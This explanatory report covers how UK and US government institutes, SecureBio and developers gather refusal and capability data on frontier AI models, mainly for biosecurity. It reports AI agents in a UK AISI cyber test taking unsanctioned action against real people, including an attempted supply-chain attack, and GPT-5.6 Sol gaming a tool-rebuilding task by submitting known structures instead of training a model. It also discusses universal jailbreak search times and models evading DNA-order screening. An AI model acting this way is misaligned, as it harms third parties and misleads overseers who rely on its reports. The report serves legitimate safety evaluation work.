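# Government institutes and biosecurity groups as sources of refusal and capability data on frontier AI models

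## What refusal and capability data are, and who collects them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Several kinds of organisation test what these models can do in dangerous fields and what help they refuse to give. The main ones are the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a testing unit at the US standards agency NIST (the US center), biosecurity groups such as SecureBio, and the companies that train and release the models (the developers). Much of the work is pre-release testing, done before the public can use a model.

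Much of this data concerns biology because so much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. Several specialists brought up Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995 and killed 13 people. They worry that AI tools would lower the barriers for the next such group.

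### What a model can do, and what it declines to do

Capability data come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when it tries. Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed marking rules. A score means little by itself, so they often give the same questions to human specialists and use their typical score as an expert baseline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of testing, describes a private biology benchmark of more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on it. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models were ahead by up to 60% relative to that baseline.

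Research involves more than answering questions, so testers also set agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own with tools such as web search or a programming environment. One task is to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model recovered on average 82% of the original tools' published performance.

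A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. It compares people who have a model with people who have other resources, usually the internet, and the difference in how well they do the task is the uplift. In one such comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with frontier models as for a group with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result doesn't show whether they could carry out the protocol in a laboratory, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical feel for a procedure that written instructions rarely convey. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists tacit knowledge among the things that make biological uplift hard to quantify.

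Red-teaming is less standardised. Specialists act as adversaries and test a model by hand, looking either for dangerous help it will give or for holes in its safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to draw sensitive biological ideas out of GPT-6.2 Astra. They judged the model weak at inventing new threats. OpenAI kept the specific findings private, saying that publishing them could point people towards harmful ideas.

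A refusal is a model's or system's decision not to give the help requested, and a refusal benchmark counts how often that happens. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, all written by specialists with doctorates, in three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The middle tier has 149 on dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss but general users should not. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately close to the boundary. A model should answer all of these harmless prompts, and without them a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

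Marshall and colleagues marked each response as an answer or a refusal. A response that contained the requested information counted as an answer even if it came with warnings, and a vague one counted as a refusal. They gave each prompt to each model ten times because the same model can respond differently each time. They did not mark whether the answers were correct, complete or usable. A weak model that readily gives bad advice can therefore score worse on this benchmark than a strong model that refuses nearly everything, while being less useful to an attacker who gets past both models' safeguards. Judging what a model offers an attacker requires both refusal and capability data.

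### One question, three configurations

Suppose a user asks how to get better results from a general laboratory technique for working with viruses, without naming a dangerous pathogen or giving a purpose. A vaccine researcher might well ask this, but so might someone who intends harm. The question would probably fall in BioTIER's middle tier.

Two kinds of safeguard can keep a hazardous answer from reaching the user. A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the model. A system-level safeguard is a separate filter or classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as hazardous.

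With full production safeguards, both the filter and the model's own training are active. The filter may block the question, so that the model's training is never tested, or it may let the question through and the model may still decline. Either way the user gets no help, and the tester records a refusal. Tests in this configuration therefore measure the combined protection that ordinary users meet. Testers can sometimes tell afterwards which layer refused. Marshall and colleagues, for example, first checked whether the developer's interface had returned a code for a blocked request, and only then had a jury of three AI models grade the text.

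Now the developer switches the filter off and the tester asks the same question. Any refusal must come from the model's training, so this configuration measures the model-level safeguard alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological filters off, rarely refused one hazardous task, although every variant with production safeguards refused it throughout. A test of the complete product would have missed this gap in the training because the filter compensated for it. Such gaps matter because attackers may find a way around a filter, and because developers can disable filters for customers they trust.

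The third configuration, called the railfree or "helpful-only" variant, is a version for testers that has no filter and no trained tendency to refuse. It answers the viral-technique question, so the tester can judge whether the answer is correct and whether it would have helped a novice or told a specialist anything new. Because no safeguard is being tested, the result measures the model's capability.

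A capability test needs a model that answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. One of SecureBio's agentic tasks measures whether a model can get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The safeguarded launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task outright, while the railfree variant got the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested by then. A tester with only the launch candidate would have recorded a zero because of OpenAI's safety training.

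OpenAI has since supplied something close to a natural experiment. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same weights (the numerical parameters that fix a model's behaviour) as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but answers more questions. On a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4% of the questions, against 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and scored 78.3% against 63.3%. Because the weights are identical, very little of that fifteen-point gap can come from a difference in knowledge.

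If testers don't have a version of the model without guardrails, they can correct for refusals arithmetically in more than one way. In an invented example, a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30.

- The raw score is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- A refusal-corrected score counts only the questions the model did not refuse: 60 out of 70, or about 86%.
- A score that treats every refusal as a correct answer is 90 out of 100, or 90%.

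SecureBio reports refusal-corrected scores, and notes that they describe performance on the questions a model answered, not the help users would get with safeguards on. For its risk classification, OpenAI uses the third method, counting every refusal as correct, to allow for capability that safety training may hide, Infobae reports. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of "High" capability, one level below the top of its scale. Neither method fully makes up for the missing answers. The refusal-corrected score assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful when a model refuses the most sensitive ones. Counting every refusal as correct avoids underestimating capability but probably overestimates it.

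Even a score from a model tested without guardrails is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompting might draw out more. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. Scores also depend on test settings. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had obtained the first figure with web search on, while the comparison models had run without it.

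Testing a model without its safeguards is useful even if the public will never get that version, because safeguards can be removed. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) is an interview with Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist whose team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The team found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. For an open-weight model, a capability score measured without refusals therefore approximates what a determined user can get from it.

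### Who collects the data

The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

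The table lists the main collectors. A dash stands where a detail lacks confirmation.

| Body | Country | Legal form | Founded | Main type of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | United Kingdom | Government organisation | 2023 | Capability tests, red-teaming of safeguards, uplift studies |
| US center | United States | Unit of NIST, in the Department of Commerce | 2024 (announced 2023) | Capability tests before and after release |
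| EU AI Office | European Union | Part of the European Commission | 2024 | Risk documentation that developers owe under the EU AI Act |
| SecureBio | United States | Nonprofit | – | Biology benchmarks, refusal data, pre-release tests |
| RAND | United States | Nonprofit research organisation | 1948 | Tests of open-weight models and of AI agents with biological tools |
| Active Site | – | – | – | Human uplift trial in a wet lab |
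| Sequitur Research | – | – | – | Agentic tasks in a simulated laboratory |
| Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Mostly United States | Companies | OpenAI 2015, Anthropic 2021 | Their own capability and safeguard tests |

Developers publish their results in system cards, which report on a model's tests and safeguards and usually appear at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the company's work to understand and mitigate the risks of that model family. A card may also include results from outside groups. Turner quotes the GPT-6.2 card's description of a Sequitur Research test in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, without further guidance once a run had begun. OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on that test.

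A card also covers only one point in time, but developers keep adjusting their filters after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the group now repeats its refusal benchmark regularly for that reason.

Some data come from joint projects. Scale AI developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, in partnership with the US center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its developers kept the questions private so that no model could learn them before being tested. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may also collect such data. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the lab's funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

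People in the field disagree about which of these bodies should do the testing. Supporters of government testing argue that governments can bring in national security expertise and, under the US center's agreements, test in classified settings. Supporters of independent biosecurity groups want specialists who choose their own methods and publish what they find, including findings a developer might have preferred to fix quietly. Those who prefer testing by developers mostly cite access, because developers hold every variant of a model, can test it throughout training, and are the ones who can repair a safeguard before release. Sceptics doubt that the tests measure real risk at all closely, whoever runs them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the measurements are from an estimate of that risk.

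## The case for testing by governments

To judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, a tester has to know what attackers can already do, and governments classify much of the best information about that. A biologist at a company can tell whether an answer is correct, but usually not whether it supplies the one step that a group under surveillance has been missing. Advocates of government testing base their case on this gap in knowledge, and some developers agree with them.

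Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a May 2026 post about new agreements with the British and American institutes, argues that tests for national security and large-scale public safety need expertise "uniquely held by" the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft runs many other kinds of test alone. The company isn't neutral, since government testing also helps it win the public's trust, but a company with its own red team has little reason to understate what that team can do.

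Supporters claim other advantages. A government institute doesn't sell the model, so a bad result costs it no revenue. It can run the same tests on the models of rival companies, which are unlikely to open their unreleased systems to one another. It can also take a worrying result straight to a minister, even if the result is too sensitive to publish. How much these advantages matter depends on how the British and American programmes work in practice, and the two differ a good deal.

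### How UK AISI tests models

The UK AI Security Institute began testing in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. It combines several methods because each one misses something. Question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat, and staff normally give a model each task ten times. One subset tests whether a model can give advice on experiments that have gone wrong. Specialists scored 44% on the biology version, and the best models of 2025 scored a little over 80%, which is almost 90% higher in relative terms.

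A model can answer many separate questions well and still be unable to write a usable plan, so UK AISI also sets long-form tasks in which the model writes a complete protocol (step-by-step instructions) for a dual-use laboratory procedure. An AI judge made up of two grading models scores the protocol's feasibility from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure would fail. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and UK AISI has confirmed the feasibility of some of them in a laboratory. A related set of tasks adds photographs, because a novice at the bench often needs help with something that is hard to describe in words. Specialists scored between 42% and 64% on those tasks, and a model first outscored them in mid-2025.

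One agent task requires the model to turn a general instruction into a finished biological design file. By late 2025, models were good at finding the information they needed but still struggled to assemble it into a complete design. UK AISI compares its biology results with its expert baselines and with the developers' own risk thresholds.

To test safeguards, staff look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a system to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, and record how long an expert needs to find one. In tests for biological misuse, the search took 10 minutes on one leading system because a publicly known weakness still worked. On another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and required a new technique. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the time taken is more informative than whether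 one was found.

A tester with access to many companies' models can find patterns that a company testing only its own models would have trouble discovering. For instance, UK AISI used attack data from a public competition to check whether more capable models had stronger safeguards, and found almost no relationship. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into its defences.

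The public gets only part of the benefit of government testing. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems in its jailbreak comparison, and it states that its report isn't meant to compare specific models or developers. So the customers of the company whose safeguards were broken in ten minutes don't know it, though ministers may.

Good testing also takes a lot of staff time. In a cyber exercise, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around a single model, including its instructions and tools. The model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup also matched an earlier level of performance with about 13% of the tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) previously budgeted. Few testers have the resources for this work, which is a practical argument for a large, well-funded institute.

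UK AISI can do none of this on unreleased models unless developers cooperate, and it cannot compel them to. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023. In December 2025 the two widened their partnership to include research. Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the partners plan joint publications. The research areas they name are monitoring models' written reasoning, AI's emotional effects on users, and its effects on the economy. Biology isn't among them, although the testing continues.

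The Microsoft agreement of May 2026 deals more directly with misuse. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* sets out work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. It doesn't mention biology by name either, and it contains no test results.

Partnerships of this kind raise concerns about independence. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the Google DeepMind deal might affect UK AISI's objectivity, William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, didn't answer directly. He said that the research was separate from the two organisations' other dealings, that it concerned future questions rather than current models, and that no money would change hands. The UK government (2025) likewise describes its wider memorandum with the company as voluntary, not legally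 binding and free of financial commitments. The lack of payment removes the simplest conflict of interest, but it is still awkward for the institute to publish a harsh verdict on a company that can withdraw its cooperation.

### The US center from 2024 to May 2026

In April 2024 the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly. That August the US institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two institutes later published the results of joint tests on one model from each company. Both models are long out of date, but the published results still show in detail how the two governments worked together.

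The first was US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November 2024. It covered biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. Staff had access to the model for a limited period before its release, and the institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it came out. According to the accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they began with a separate development set of tasks and read the results by hand to find anything that was holding the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the software before running the full tests, to imitate users who have had time to learn how to get the best out of a model. They still expected real users to discover techniques that they had missed.

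For biology, the US center used part of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that then had 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. The questions cover practical research tasks, such as interpreting tables in papers or working with DNA and protein sequences. The center preferred them to textbook questions because models already matched specialists on many textbook tests, and a slightly higher score on those would have been little evidence of risk. Without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse than PhD-level specialists in every category tested except tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat both the specialists and the comparison models on the sequence questions.

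UK AISI also tested the model's biological capabilities but published none of those findings. The US center reported that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and UK AISI reported that it could also circumvent them routinely.

US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* a month later. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with biology, and the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with cyber. On the biology questions, o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models, and its scores again rose when it had bioinformatics tools. The tested version had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors. They warned that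 a better-tuned version might do better. UK AISI again kept its biology findings private.

A private tester would struggle to assemble that group of agencies. Yet the US center's published biology results were based on multiple-choice questions, mainly from a benchmark that a university could have run with the same early access. If classified knowledge shaped biology testing in 2024, neither government released that work. The published tests give outsiders little evidence for the main argument for government testing, and none against it.

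The comparison between rival companies was also loose, even though their models got the same questions. In the Anthropic test, the institutes had tuned their agent software mainly for the two Claude models. They did this to give the new model the best chance, so that they would be less likely to miss a dangerous jump in capability. But the tuning could also produce arbitrary differences, and the institutes cautioned that their results couldn't reliably rank the models. The institutes also gave every model the same number of attempts, whatever it cost to run.

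In May 2026, the US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who confirmed that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running under updated terms. The center could therefore test models from five competing developers, before and after release. NIST states that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Staff from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that the center convenes on AI and national security.

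The institutional case for government testing looks strong. The center has access to unreleased models from several competing developers and can test them in a classified setting, and its officials can call on other agencies. The public evidence is much weaker. NIST's announcement of the agreements includes neither biology results for any model nor the number of the 40-odd evaluations that covered biology.

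### Whether ministers listen

A government tester can brief ministers only if they are willing to listen. UK AISI is closely linked to the rest of the British government. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but these links help its findings reach people who have them.

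The US center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to act on its advice. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Commerce Department took down the section of its website about the May agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

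Money is part of the difference. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. It also notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none by the US center. This may partly reflect what each body chooses or is allowed to disclose, so it's weak evidence about the quality of the center's work, but it does show that UK AISI contributes more to what the public can read.

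Some American lawmakers want to strengthen the center. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million for it, compared with about $15 million in 2026. A more modest bill would raise its funding to $20 million and write its role into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to push aside. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that American officials ought to be able to do what UK AISI does because the leading developers are American. Microsoft supports the center's work in its post but does not ask for a larger budget.

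Even a well-funded institute belongs to a government with economic aims. Governments don't sell the models they test, but they want the companies that do to invest. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, because the department's main task of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Britain has a similar tension. The press release on the government's memorandum with Google DeepMind also celebrated more than £24 billion of private investment committed to British technology in a single month.

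### Other countries and the International Network

Other governments have set up their own institutes. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Many national institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on shared testing practice. Shared practice is needed because testers' choices can affect results. In the o1 test, for example, the result depended partly on how the testers had patched the software around the model.

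The network's publications so far are mostly about method. UK AISI's blog describes a joint exercise from July 2025 on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Posts from February and July 2026, the second after a meeting in Seoul, cover points of agreement and open questions in evaluation. None of these summaries mentions a biology test.

Individual countries have made similar agreements with each other. Canada's institute has had a partnership with UK AISI since 2024. In the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agree to share information about frontier capabilities, evaluation practice and research findings. The Australian government says they will also do joint research and support the network. Such agreements could spare a smaller institute from building every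 test itself, but they don't in themselves produce data on any model.

Microsoft mentions work with institutions in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India to extend AILuminate, a family of safety and security benchmarks, to more languages and cultures. This is useful for refusal data because a safeguard developed mainly in English may work less well in another language. It doesn't provide biology scores for particular models, though, and on the published record the case for testing by governments still rests mostly on the British and American programmes.

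### How much of the work is about biology

UK AISI still wrote about biology on its blog in 2026, but much less than about cyber. Of roughly forty posts up to 26 October, about a third deal with cyber attack or defence, judging by their titles and summaries, and only two are about biology. Most of the others are about the behaviour of AI agents, engineering tools or agreements with other bodies. The imbalance is greater for tests of particular models. Before October, every 2026 post with a frontier model in its title (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra) was about cyber.

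UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so a short list of biology posts doesn't prove that it did little biology testing. But outsiders can't tell how much it did. The two joint publications still omit UK AISI's biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results without naming the models behind them, so readers can't use it to find out how a given model performs.

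Expertise in national security hasn't prevented accidents in UK AISI's own cyber testing. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that others rely on. It has since changed the security of its tests and acknowledges that work remains.

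The two biology posts, both published on 26 October 2026, concern biological AI tools, which are specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but keep the code and trained model private, partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by UK AISI and SecureBio, tested whether withholding the code and model still works as a precaution now that AI agents can write code and train models themselves.

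Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access. It had the training data, 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper. The researchers then measured "reproduction fidelity", where 100% means that the agent's version did as well as the published tool on a single measure of performance. The averages below come from three attempts per condition at rebuilding ProteinMPNN, a widely used public tool that designs protein sequences to fit a given structure.

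| Model | With the abstract only | With the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |

The full paper added only about five to nine percentage points, and those differences are uncertain with three attempts each. For a simpler tool whose code has never been public, all four models averaged between 99% and 102% whichever text they had. An attempt cost between about $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. If these results hold more widely, a developer can't rely on withholding its code as a safeguard once it has described the tool and others can obtain suitable training data.

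A score above 100% means only that the agent optimised hard for one measure, and the researchers don't claim that it built a better tool overall. They also found moderate evidence that the models remembered parts of the public tools from training, which would make those tools easier to rebuild than secret ones. No agent clearly succeeded in rebuilding the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on that tool, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that it had submitted a table of known protein structures instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 23% with the full paper, and Claude Fable 5 refused the task.

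This is biology data on named frontier models, with a government institute among the authors, but it covers a fairly narrow ability. A model's success at rebuilding a protein-design tool is weak evidence about whether it could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work.

The second October study tested a safeguard used by some developers of open-weight biological models, who remove data on viruses before training in the hope that the finished model will be poor at tasks involving them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without such data. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in bigger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved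 only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins between the smallest size and the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Further training at modest cost restored most of what filtering had removed. A developer could have made its safeguard sound reassuring by reporting only the initial protection, but UK AISI had no such product to defend. The work wasn't purely governmental, since researchers from SecureBio, Oxford and the Broad Institute contributed to it.

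## The case for testing by independent biosecurity groups

UK AISI worked with SecureBio on both biology studies it published in October 2026. SecureBio is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its staff have years of laboratory experience. Donoughe writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his farewell post as head of the group's AI team, that he was a research biologist for 16 years. His successor, Jasper Götting, trained as a virologist.

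People who favour testing by groups like this argue that biology calls for such a background, because advice on a failed experiment can sound right but contain errors that only someone who has done the experiment would notice. They also value SecureBio's freedom to keep its questions private, put every developer's models through the same procedure, and publish results when a government can't or won't. The British and American institutes have withheld results, whereas SecureBio has published biology scores for several named OpenAI models, along with weaknesses in their safeguards.

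The developers accept part of this argument. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), writes that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" and supplement a company's own expertise, though only "in appropriate contexts".

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it published in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, and academic partners. It measures whether a model can work out why an experiment failed and what to try next. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from inside the project, 57 virologists helped develop the 322 questions. Many of the questions came from obscure practical problems the scientists had met in their own experiments.

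A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to choose the right explanations or next steps. *Biological weapons development*, a page on the AI risk tracking site TakeOverBench, reports that the designers wanted to test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work, that is hard to find by searching the web, and that other experts have confirmed in peer review. Peer review keeps the answers from resting on one scientist's habits. The knowledge has to be hard to find because a question that any search engine can answer shows little about what a model adds to the internet.

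That condition may be stricter than the risk requires. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Götting argues that getting all the information in one synthesized answer is starkly different from trying, probably without success, to find the pieces yourself. A model could therefore help someone a lot with material that is already online, and the VCT would largely not measure that help.

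The test covers laboratory methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio left out anything overtly hazardous, as well as general molecular biology, which it tests separately. The multiple-choice questions require the test-taker to select every correct option, so guessing seldom works. A question with five options, for example, has 31 possible selections, and only one is right.

SecureBio gave three dozen experts parts of the test. Each got questions from their own specialty that they had neither written nor reviewed, and they could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*.

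The specialists' 22% average looks suspiciously low. Strict marking probably explains some of it, since someone who finds three of four correct options still gets the question wrong. Experts may also disagree about the answers. Donoughe writes that scientists generally overestimate how far they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. Peer review should catch the worst disagreements, but I wouldn't read the 22% as the share of virology that virologists know.

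 The comparison between people and models is sturdier than either score alone, because both faced the same kind of question under the same marking.

When the test came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. GPT-4o, which had been public for almost a year, did better than 53% of the experts, according to AI Frontiers. A widely used model had therefore matched the typical specialist before anyone had a test that could show it, which is a fair argument for building such tests early.

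Those scores are now out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Late that year, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reports the two Astra scores as refusal-corrected, and its chart shows an expert baseline of 21.6%.

On a test with fixed options, a model may pick up clues in the wording of the options and reach the right answer without knowing the virology. SecureBio has since produced an updated version, VCT-v2, which it describes as more "shortcut-resistant". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and its score should have fallen on the new one if it had relied heavily on shortcuts. This is mildly reassuring about the older results, although the two versions may also differ in difficulty.

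### The rest of the suite

An attacker would need many skills besides virology troubleshooting. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai explains that the group tries to measure one specific capability per test. It can then combine the tests relevant to a particular route to an attack, and recombine them if a different route starts to look more worrying.

Three other question sets accompany the VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test applies the same practical approach to a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers the everyday techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%. World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and a grader marks the written answers against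 a list of required and forbidden points. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on this set. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, writes in his part of Donoughe's post that human experts score under 15%.

A single test can misrepresent a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on the pathogen questions but worse on molecular biology and rare expertise, and SecureBio found no distinct increase in biological capability overall.

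*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes these three sets as non-public. Keeping them private protects the answers but stops other scientists from checking the questions. SecureBio licenses evaluations to several developers, so its tests are not secret from everyone in the industry.

The other tests are agentic:

- ABC-Bench has three tasks on the way to assembling a piece of DNA: designing the fragments, getting an order past suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot.
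- ABLE has nine tasks in which a model plans and carries out a dual-use protein-design project with specialised biological AI tools. SecureBio keeps it for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly.
- ReproBAIT is the tool-rebuilding test that SecureBio runs with UK AISI. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* gives early results for six frontier models, three of which refused every task. The other three could often find information and choose suitable tools, but they were inconsistent at planning and at using what they knew about biology.

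Expert baselines for agentic work are expensive. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming, and paid them $200 per finished task, with up to five hours allowed for each. The baseline took 175 hours of expert time but yielded only 9 to 13 usable results per task. The experts averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on the screening task and 20% on the robot task. Every model tested beat the median expert on all three.

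That is less dramatic than it sounds, because all three tasks involved writing code, and SecureBio acknowledges in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that the biologists fell behind most consistently on coding. The group also concedes that paid volunteers are an imperfect stand-in for a motivated attacker. People were most competitive on the screening task, which has no published procedure and depends more on biological creativity.

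Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using a harmless commercial kit. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the scripts, and a human assistant loaded them and passed back any error messages but made no corrections. The DNA came out as intended in all three experiments. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, perhaps because the assistant kept returning errors until the script ran, whereas in simulation the model didn't always check its own work.

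ReproBAIT shows why it helps to have biologists look at the output as well as the score. On the most complex tool, which generates protein structures, Claude Opus 5's two best attempts reached 57.9% and 60.0% of the original's performance. But Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that almost none of those structures contained a beta sheet, one of the two main patterns into which natural proteins fold, while 98 of the original tool's 100 structures did. Structures without sheets may pass the automatic check more easily, so even 60% probably overstates the model's performance.

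### Manual probing

For GPT-5.5, SecureBio also had three of its own scientists question the model by hand. All three have doctorates, and they have a combined 36 years of practical experience in virology and microbiology. They spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions to assess how willing the model was to answer high-risk questions and how much it knew.

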